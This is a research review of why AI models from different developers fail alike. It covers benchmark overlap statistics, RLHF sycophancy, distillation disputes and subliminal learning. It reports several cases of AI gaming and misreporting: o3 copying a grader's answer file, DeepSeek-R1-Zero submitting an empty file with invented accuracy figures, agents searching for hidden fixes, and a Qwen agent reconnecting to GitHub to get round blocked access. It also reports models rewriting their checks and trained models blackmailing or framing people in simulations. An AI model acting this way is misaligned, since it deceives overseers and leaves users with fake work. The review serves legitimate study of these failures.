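Every model failed often, but the best avoided six times as many traps as the worst. Wu and colleagues say that performance closely follows general reasoning ability. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI fit this, but DeepSeek's show the opposite, with the older R1 doing better than both V4 models. V4-Flash also avoided fewer than half as many traps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash at its highest effort matches the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests.

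Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5.1 each avoided about 27% of the traps. Gemini went ahead without detecting the problem in 49% of cases, and detected it but complied anyway in 23%. For GLM, the figures were 29% and 44%. The two models would probably need different fixes.

Wu and colleagues measured shared failures for each pair of models by dividing the number of requests that both failed by the number that at least one failed. The weaker open models overlapped most, and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped least with other models. They attribute this pattern to both a capability threshold and the way developers trained the models.

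This measure doesn't correct for chance, and models that fail nearly every request will share most of their failures even if those failures are unrelated. By chance, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would score about 0.81, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would score about 0.33. Failure rates alone could therefore produce the reported pattern, even if there were no capability threshold and training had no influence on which requests each model fails.

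The choice of requests adds to the overlap. Wu and colleagues kept requests that fooled a strong reasoning model and rewrote those it handled too easily. They say the benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The selection may also have favoured failures like those of the model used to build the test.

### Agents that game tests

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* tests compared harmful behaviour in 16 models. Several tests from 2026 measured behaviour closer to that of B's and C's models.

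*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks, such as searching a log or training a small predictive model. Each task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers intended for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

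The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developer was a poor predictor of the rate, since DeepSeek-V3's was only 0.6%. V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining but had different post-training.

Thaman also found that models with cheating rates near zero on this benchmark's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so even a model with a rate of 0% might still cheat occasionally.

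Difficulty mattered in a November 2026 test as well. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models from six developers three attempts at each of 20 problems from large software projects. The models saw each project as it was before its programmers fixed the problem. Gui removed the fix from the project's records and blocked internet access, so the models could not copy it.

Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Some searched the project's history for later changes, some its underlying storage for deleted ones, and some the rest of the computer. These attempts were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest. The models differed in whether they tried, how often, and how far they went. All of them had the same tools and instructions, so those differences come from the models.

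Gui argues that this is a shortcut learned in training, not a sign of intelligence. Developers often build coding exercises for reinforcement learning by taking a project back to an earlier date. If they do it carelessly, the later fix stays in the files, and a model that finds it earns the reward. The searches Gui saw would work well in such an exercise, which supports the training explanation. But a model that understands how programmers store old versions might also look there. The test includes no model known to have avoided such training. Gui also chose problems hard enough to provoke cheating. The most severe category includes looking through installed software, which an honest programmer might also do.

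Task difficulty complicates the capability explanation. A more capable model can think of more ways to cheat, but it also finds fewer problems hard enough to need them. On a fixed set of tasks, it could therefore cheat less. Two developers' models might also cheat at similar rates despite differing in capability, because the stronger model rarely needs to cheat and the weaker one rarely sees how.

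In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle in runs of ten games, remembering earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 never did in this set-up. The models that cheated often needed several games to discover how, and once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. The need to discover the trick fits the capability explanation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also share a training step that Alibaba and Moonshot don't use.

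Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are on the same side of that divide, but they were at opposite extremes on AM-Bench, the test of misaligned behaviour described earlier. Evidence that B's model games one kind of test is weak evidence about how it would behave on another, and even weaker evidence about how A's model would behave.

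## How could capability alone make unrelated models fail alike?

Even if two developers had never shared training text, methods or teacher models, their models might still fail alike because both are capable. Some tasks may defeat any model, and capable models may come to represent the world in the same way. Some failures require abilities that weak models lack, and capable models may find the same shortcuts to their goals.

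### Tasks that are hard for everyone

Two unrelated models can fail together more often than expected from their failure rates, because some tasks are harder than others. In this example, two independent models take a test whose second half is much harder than its first.

| Tasks | Each model fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard half | 19% | 3.61% |
| All tasks | 10% | 1.81% |

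Anyone who looked only at the overall rate of 10% would expect the models to fail together on 1% of tasks. The general formula is:

chance that both fail = m² + v

Here m is the average failure rate and v is its variance, the average squared distance of each task's failure rate from m. The failure rate in each half of the test is 9 percentage points from m, so v is 0.09², or 0.0081, and m² is 0.01. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for both models. If they aren't, v is replaced by the covariance of the two models' failure rates, which can be zero or negative.

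For two such models, error consistency equals v / (m × (1 − m)), which is only 0.09 here. It can be much higher if failures cluster on a few tasks. Suppose two stronger models fail half the time on one task in ten and never fail on the rest. Each fails 5% of the time overall, but they fail together on 2.5% of tasks, ten times the rate expected if differences in difficulty are ignored, and their error consistency is 0.47. Models could therefore become more alike as they improve, if improvement removes the easy failures and leaves a few tasks on which they all still fail. But halving both failure rates in the first example would reduce error consistency to 0.04.

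The idea comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which then ran a million more.

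Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were inherently harder. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

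Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) had already modeled such coincident errors mathematically. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, credits them with the key idea that the demands on a program vary in difficulty. It also examines whether debugging, which makes each version more reliable, also makes the versions less diverse.

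Difficulty sometimes comes from what the solver has learned rather than from the task itself. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all university students, most had taken several computer science courses, and they could consult the same reference books. Some of the mistakes they shared may have come from what they had learned. Similarly, a question may be hard for every language model because the web has little information about it or repeats the same error.

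### Failing together on easy tasks

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether pairs of models fail together more often than difficulty can explain. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. For each pair, they defined a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They then estimated each model's chance of failing at that difficulty and multiplied the two chances to get the expected rate of joint failure. With their standard weighting, each question scores:

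(1 − difficulty) × (joint failure − expected joint failure)

For each question, joint failure is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. A pair's index is the average of these values over all questions. Simulations of independent models show how high the index could go by chance.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.9 and each of two models has a 90% chance of failing it. If both fail, the score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.02. On a question with a difficulty of 0.1, where each has a 10% chance of failing, a joint failure scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89. Joint failures on easy questions count for more because most other models can answer those questions, so when two capable models both fail one, a shared blind spot is a better explanation than lack of ability.

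Kuai and colleagues found some support for this weighting when they had three models judge other models' answers. The judges tended to be too generous to models that shared a high index with them. The rank correlation between the index and this excess generosity was 0.51 on further multiple-choice questions and 0.44 on math problems. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.03.

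After allowing for question difficulty, many pairs of models still failed together more than expected, especially within the Llama family. A companion measure tests whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than the other models' wrong answers would predict. It linked GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three developers. Shared difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain why models fail together, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity barely changed with difficulty. But models of the same generation tend to have similar abilities and training recipes, and Kuai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

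A blind spot shared by all the models barely affects the index, because the index counts it as question difficulty, as Tieman and Markou's baseline does. The test therefore can't show whether a question that most models get wrong is hard in itself or hard because of how developers trained the models.

Difficulty could explain why B's and C's models cheat on the same tasks. In Gui's test, models looked for the hidden fix mostly on the hardest problems, presumably because they couldn't solve them honestly. But difficulty doesn't explain why a stuck model cheats instead of handing over unfinished code and admitting that it doesn't work.

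### Converging on the same picture of the world

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Text and images are like shadows of the same world, so models that learn from either might represent that world in the same way.

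Huh and colleagues give three reasons why greater capability might lead unrelated models to similar representations. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and they suggest that this preference grows stronger with size.

Huh and colleagues compared two models by checking whether both placed the same examples close together. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely on which captioned pictures were alike. The highest score in that comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

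If B's and C's models sort situations in the same way, they may confuse the same ones. But a more accurate picture of the world should also lead to fewer mistakes, and Huh and colleagues expect models to make fewer false statements as they grow. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately. Models could then share errors because they share data, which would support the training explanation. Gaming a test needn't involve a mistake about the world, since a model may cheat because it understands how the test works.

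Research in 2026 weakened parts of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated, because their lists of numbers are longer and they have more layers in which to search for a match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language-model capability and similarity in the overall arrangement of the examples fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and agreement about which examples are neighbours stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement on broader relationships also tends to grow with capacity, but that the trend weakens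 as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original comparison of text and images used only 1,024 examples, so two models might choose the same neighbour because there was nothing closer. With 15 million examples, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The researchers also found that among recent language models, agreement with vision models no longer rose with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, although the trend partly continued on older tests of language prediction.

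Whether more capable models are more alike can depend on the measure. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained each of 14 language models to show 75 behaviours, such as answering in French, by adding a fixed list of numbers to each layer. They then compared how the 75 additions were arranged in different models. More capable pairs of models agreed more on which behaviours were closer together and which were further apart (a correlation of 0.68 between agreement and capability) and on nearest neighbours (0.40). A third measure, more sensitive to the exact geometry, showed no increase. All 14 models had already been through instruction tuning, so they also had some training in common.

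### Shared world or shared data?

Even where models converge, the cause may be their data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that stronger models trained on the same data might become more alike because they are better at learning its quirks. Convergence between models trained on different datasets would be better evidence that they are learning about the world, and convergence between language and vision models would be even stronger evidence.

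Koepke and colleagues found that last kind of evidence to be weak. Language models agree with one another much more closely. Across six language models from different families, similarity judgements for captions within the same category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. But these models also learn from much of the same web text. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce broad agreement even between language and vision models. For language models, nobody has yet separated the effect of shared data from that of a shared world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about what the representations are converging towards.

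Some evidence supports the idea that models become alike because they learn about the same world. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports an MIT study of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which developed similar representations despite different inputs, architectures and tasks. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 language and vision models by the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". Average agreement was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between language and vision models, where 1 means identical directions. Agreement rose with model size. Among models with the same training objective, the choice of dataset made little difference, which counts against the idea that models merely share quirks in their data. The objective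 did make a difference, so similarity still depended partly on how the models were trained. The study didn't include the largest frontier models.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated far more often than DeepSeek-V3 in Thaman's tests, although both began post-training from the same base model and therefore with the same representations.

### Being able to fail and being likely to

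Some failures require an ability. A model can't exploit a flaw in a test if it can't find the flaw. It also can't behave well only during tests unless it can recognise a test, which may depend on its size. For test gaming, the two parts of the failure are:

rate of gaming = chance of finding a flaw × chance of using a flaw once found

More capable models are clearly more likely to find a flaw, but they may not be more likely to use it once they find it. Knowing that two models can both find a flaw therefore may not tell us whether either will use it.

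Suppose every model uses 5% of the flaws it finds. A weak model that finds a flaw in 4% of tasks will game 0.2% of them. A strong model that finds one in 60% of tasks will game 3%, fifteen times as many, although it is no more inclined to cheat. This increase would matter to A's customers whatever its cause. But the strong model's rate would be 0% if it never used the flaws it found, and 30% if it used half of them.

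If capability only makes gaming possible, weak models should rarely do it, and strong models should vary widely. If capability also makes gaming likely, strong models should do it at consistently high rates. The wide range in Thaman's results looks more like the first pattern, although some strong models may have rarely cheated only because they could do the tasks honestly.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* offers some evidence that ability and behaviour can come from different stages of training. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers per layer raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard fine-tuning method, whose changes can vary with each input, reached 74.5%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the expertise and needed only a small change to use it.

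They then tried the same push on versions of an earlier Olmo model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training. In the version saved after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the push raised accuracy at sorting texts into categories from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, versions given the push did no better than always choosing the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. So a small push couldn't bring out an ability that pretraining hadn't yet formed.

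None of these tasks involved cheating, but if test gaming works the same way, every capable model could have the ability to do it, and a small difference in post-training could determine which models do. A model that can find a flaw can also report it, and one that understands software well should be better at recognizing that a user wouldn't want a fake solution. Greater capability could therefore make a model more or less likely to cheat, depending on how its developer trained it.

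### Useful shortcuts and the goals they serve

According to one argument, capability makes these failures likely because some actions, such as keeping access to tools, getting more computing time and satisfying whoever checks the work, help with almost any goal. A more capable agent can consider more actions and predict their results better, so it is more likely to find these actions. Agents with different goals might therefore behave alike, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this view, B's and C's models game tests because it is an easy way to get their work accepted, and other capable agents would discover this too.

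The usual reply is that training determines which goals a system pursues. Editing the test file helps an agent whose goal is a passing result, but it hurts an agent whose goal is working code, because it destroys information about whether the code is correct. If B and C both rewarded their models for passing checks, the models may share a shortcut because training gave them the same goal.

A defender of the capability explanation could answer that approval is useful to an agent whatever its goal. An agent that wants to write good software for years has a reason to pass today's review, even by cheating. But this argument applies only if the agent plans beyond the current task and cares what happens later. A model can rewrite a test file without doing either, so the failures of B's and C's models are weak evidence for the argument.

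Capable agents might also find different shortcuts. Huh and colleagues use the principle that easier goals have more solutions. Passing a loose test is an easy goal, and B's and C's models do it in different ways. Capability might therefore lead both models to game tests without leading them to the same method. If several developers' models used the same odd trick when simpler ones were available, common training would be a better explanation than capability.

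If capability is enough to cause test gaming, capable models should game tests however they were trained. E's model should do so about as often as B's when the tasks are equally hard for both and the tests' flaws are equally easy to exploit, even though E never rewarded its model for passing tests. D's weaker model should rarely game tests, despite being trained on loose ones. If capability only makes gaming possible, D's model should still rarely do it, but E's might never do it.

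## What do developers' training recipes share, and how could it produce the same failures?

Developers train their models on much of the same web text and on the outputs of one another's models (distillation). They also reward answers that people like and solutions that pass automatic checks. Any of these practices could cause the same failures in different developers' models. The experimental evidence is strongest for automatic checks and distillation and weakest for web text, although developers probably share more of that than anything else.

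### Web text

A base model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If most pages about a subject repeat a myth, the myth is the best prediction, and any model trained on those pages will tend to repeat it. A more capable model may repeat it more reliably, because it has learned the pages better.

Several developers have said that they start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They then discard most of it, and this filtering could make their data more alike. For example, if two developers keep pages that read like textbooks, both may lose the forum posts that correct textbooks. But the developers of the most capable models rarely publish their data or filters, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

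There is also little evidence that shared web text alone makes models fail alike. The Falcon, Llama and Mistral base models that Goel and colleagues compared had presumably learned from overlapping text, yet their answers were much less alike than those of the instruction-tuned versions. This weakly suggests that web text produces strong similarity only when combined with later training.

Web pages include text written by other models, as well as news reports, research papers and fiction that describe AI misbehaviour. A model might learn from these descriptions how AI systems cheat, or that an AI system that cheats is probably bad in other ways too.

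In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested what such text can do. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents, written by Claude models, that presented gaming a test as a useful way to expose its faults. These were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model began to speak well of test gaming, even when challenged. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail.

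The documents were supposed to make cheating seem harmless, so that a model that learned to cheat would behave well otherwise. Instead, the model learned to cheat faster than one that hadn't seen the documents, and it misbehaved more in unrelated simulations. In one simulation it had the chance to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it had the chance to frame a colleague for breaking the law. The average misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them.

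Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated cheating with bad behaviour, and the invented documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. If the association came from web text that most developers use, similar reinforcement learning could push all their models towards similar misconduct. But the experiment doesn't show that the association came from web text. The invented documents also made up half of the added training data, a far larger share than stories about AI misbehaviour would have in a web crawl.

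### Human feedback and flattery

Developers say they use human feedback, which has a well-understood side effect called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a rater chooses between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. The rater may choose agreement because it feels more supportive, or because the rater makes the same mistake. The reward model learns from such choices to score agreement more highly, and training then makes the language model agree more often.

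Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every correction. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2. A model that was more accurate on the subject, and agreed only 1% of the time before training, would reach about 3% and 7%. The same biased reward therefore adds the most wrong answers where a model is uncertain.

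Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a reward that favours it on average. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose raters compare agreeing answers with corrections in ten pairs. In nine pairs, they choose agreement 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20 in favour of agreement. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 5% of the time, a gap of 2.94 in favour of the correction. The average gap favours correction by 0.11, so gentle training would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

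Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user who has suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

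The share of questions with a biased reward was similar across reward models with different designs. Two developers could therefore produce sycophantic models without sharing any data, if both rely on raters who like agreement. But capability may also matter, since earlier studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistake in it.

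Developers may also get their feedback from the same source. They rarely say which companies supply their raters, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. If Claude rates a certain kind of bad answer too highly, DeepSeek's model could learn to produce it.

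### A common style

Many models write alike, with polished phrasing, hedges and a very regular structure. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this comes from post-training. The researchers gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from essays, stories and news articles, then ran the output through AI-writing detectors. The most accurate detector, Pangram, flagged 9.2% of the base models' text and 98.5% of the post-trained models' text. Some of the gap came from the prompts, because the post-trained models received theirs in a chat format. With identical prompts, the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage points for the three pairs of models tested.

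Capability doesn't explain the style. Pangram flagged as AI-written 99.2% of the text from Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 98.2% of the text from the 32-billion-parameter version.

Anand and colleagues also looked for the style inside 11 post-trained models. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers averaged these lists for each post-trained model and subtracted the average for its base model. The result, called a direction, represents the average difference that post-training made. They removed this direction from the model's calculations while it wrote. In seven models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing random directions, which they tried in four models, lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points.

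Post-training therefore left a similar trace in models from three developers. But five of the seven models were Qwen models, and the researchers calculated each model's direction separately, so they didn't show that different families share the same direction. Removing the direction had little effect on two models from the Allen Institute, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, although Pangram flagged nearly all of their text too. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began post-training from the same base model, yet removing the direction lowered the detection rate by 6 points for Tülu and 73 for Llama. Models can evidently end up with a similar style through different internal changes.

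The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the style comes from human feedback. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers written by OpenAI's models and may have picked up their style.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Automatic checks avoid the biases of human raters, but they have gaps too. In a simple example from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to say whether a piece of code contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the code fail, which a program can confirm. If it answers "correct", the program can only check whether the code passes some tests.

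Suppose the code has a bug that the tests miss. A model that answers "correct" always gets the reward, although the answer is wrong. A model that answers "buggy" gets it only if it finds an input that exposes the bug, which it might do one time in five. Answering "correct" therefore earns five times as much reward on average. As the model gets better at finding bugs, honest attempts earn more, but by then it may already have learned to answer "correct" even when the code is buggy.

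The checker's flaws can determine how a model cheats. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with exactly calculable correct scores and trained models against seven kinds of flawed checker, including one that looked only at the final outcome and one that was a language model acting as a judge. The researchers examined the checker and did a short trial run, and from these predicted which kind of cheating each training run would produce. If B and C used checkers with the same flaw, their models could have learned the same trick independently.

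*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a language model that was trained to solve mathematics problems while a smaller model checked its answers. After about 450 rounds of training, its rewards began to rise well above what the correctness of its answers justified. The model had learned to give answers that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a single bracket or a long stretch of gibberish. The same training with other checkers didn't produce this behaviour. Capability doesn't generally lead a model to give such answers, so the checker is a much better explanation.

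A loose check doesn't always lead to cheating, however. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model has to combine numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the check.

Eight models went through reinforcement learning on this task, and only two learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at solving the puzzles instead. Greater size didn't lead to more cheating in this pair, but the loose check also affected the two models differently.

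Hard tasks make cheating more likely. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) explains that shortcuts overtake honest solutions earliest on difficult software projects, where a model rarely finds a real solution. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces, so if honest attempts almost never succeed and a shortcut occasionally does, nearly all the reward goes to the shortcut. A developer that trains on harder tasks to make its model more capable may therefore also teach it to cheat.

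### A developer's own account

Gui suspected that coding models search for hidden fixes because they learned to in training. Alibaba described this happening to one of its own models in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The company's researchers trained an agent on real software projects, each restored to a point before programmers had fixed some problem. They knew the fix could remain in a project's history, so they removed the later changes and the links to the online copy.

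As training went on, the agent found other ways to get the fix. It reconnected the project to GitHub, the website where the original was stored, or downloaded a fresh copy. The agent needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so the researchers couldn't cut it off entirely. They blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a tool for downloading it. When they read through the agent's work afterwards, the cheating had effectively stopped.

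This supports Gui's explanation, but it doesn't rule out capability. The report says the agent learned these tricks as it became more capable. The same training improved its coding and rewarded it for finding the fix, so the two explanations are hard to separate even within a single run.

Some of the training tasks came from public collections that other developers can also use, so two developers could train on the same projects with the same leaked fixes. Developers of proprietary models say much less about their tasks and checkers, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

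### From cheating to wider misconduct

Learning to cheat on code can also make a model misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny found this even in models that hadn't seen the invented documents. By the end of training, Llama-3.3-70B cheated on nearly every problem by hard-coding the expected answers or ending the program before the tests ran. Its misbehaviour in the unrelated simulations rose at about the same time as its cheating. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models behaved better when they trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. The wider misconduct therefore came from learning to cheat rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

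Researchers prevented most of it by telling the model in the training prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but in the other simulations it behaved about as well as models that never had. If this works in general, two developers could use the same flawed tasks and get very different models because of one line in a prompt. However, Jose and Stastny note that another group tried to replicate the result and found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

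The experiment pushed the model much harder towards cheating than ordinary training would, because an honest solution could not pass the tests and the prompt contained hints about how to cheat. The experiment shows that this kind of training can cause wider misconduct in a capable model, but not that it usually does.

### How much do developers copy from one another?

Distillation is common, and developers often disclose it. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, listed the DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI models used in training Olmo 3. The dispute is about distillation that the teacher model's developer has forbidden.

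In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive questions |

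Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with all three developers and uses the findings to argue for controls on chip exports, so it benefits if they look serious.

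Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

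Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. AsiaOne also reports that, according to a US official, Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

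*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products on openly released Chinese models. These products inherit the Chinese model's weights, which ties them more closely to that model than training on its answers would.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a student model has in common with its teacher, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of the exchanges they used for training, or in which models. Copying is also selective, since a developer that asks Claude only about code will collect examples of how Claude codes but few of how it handles other requests. Anthropic warns that models trained this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards. In Wu and colleagues' test of impossible requests, MiniMax-M2.7 avoided far fewer traps than Claude Opus 4.7, so if MiniMax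 did learn from Claude, it didn't pick up Claude's caution.

### How a student copies a failure

Cheating can spread from a teacher model to its student even when few of the teacher's answers contain it. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt about 16,000 of their number puzzles and kept the 15,599 answers that passed the check. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the check so that it would accept anything. These answers also passed and made up 1.2% of the data, or about 190 examples.

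The researchers then used this data to fine-tune the models that hadn't learned to cheat on their own, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating was close to zero after fine-tuning but rose quickly in several models during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The 190 or so bad examples in the data were the cause, because when the researchers removed them before fine-tuning, the same model hardly cheated and solved more puzzles honestly.

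Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also copied its teacher's method, nearly always rewriting the check as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without a teacher, changed the target number instead. A shared method may therefore be a sign that one developer's model learned from another's, or that both learned from a common teacher.

The cheating spread to other tasks. On a separate set of programming problems, 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions were cheats, compared with 38% after both stages of training. The trained model hard-coded the answers to the visible tests in these problems, although its training had taught it to rewrite the check.

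Some models were less susceptible than others. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, with or without the bad examples. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles. But it reached about 80% in another experiment, where 5% to 20% of its fine-tuning examples were cheats, so its low rate in the main experiment wasn't due to a lack of ability.

In this experiment, models from Alibaba picked up a failure from an OpenAI model. Someone who tested only the finished models might have concluded that models learn to rewrite tests once they reach a certain ability. The cheating stayed in the training data because the researchers kept every answer that passed the tests, as many developers do.

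### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing visible cheating may not be enough, because a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes long lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists, which never mention owls, then names the owl as its favourite animal.

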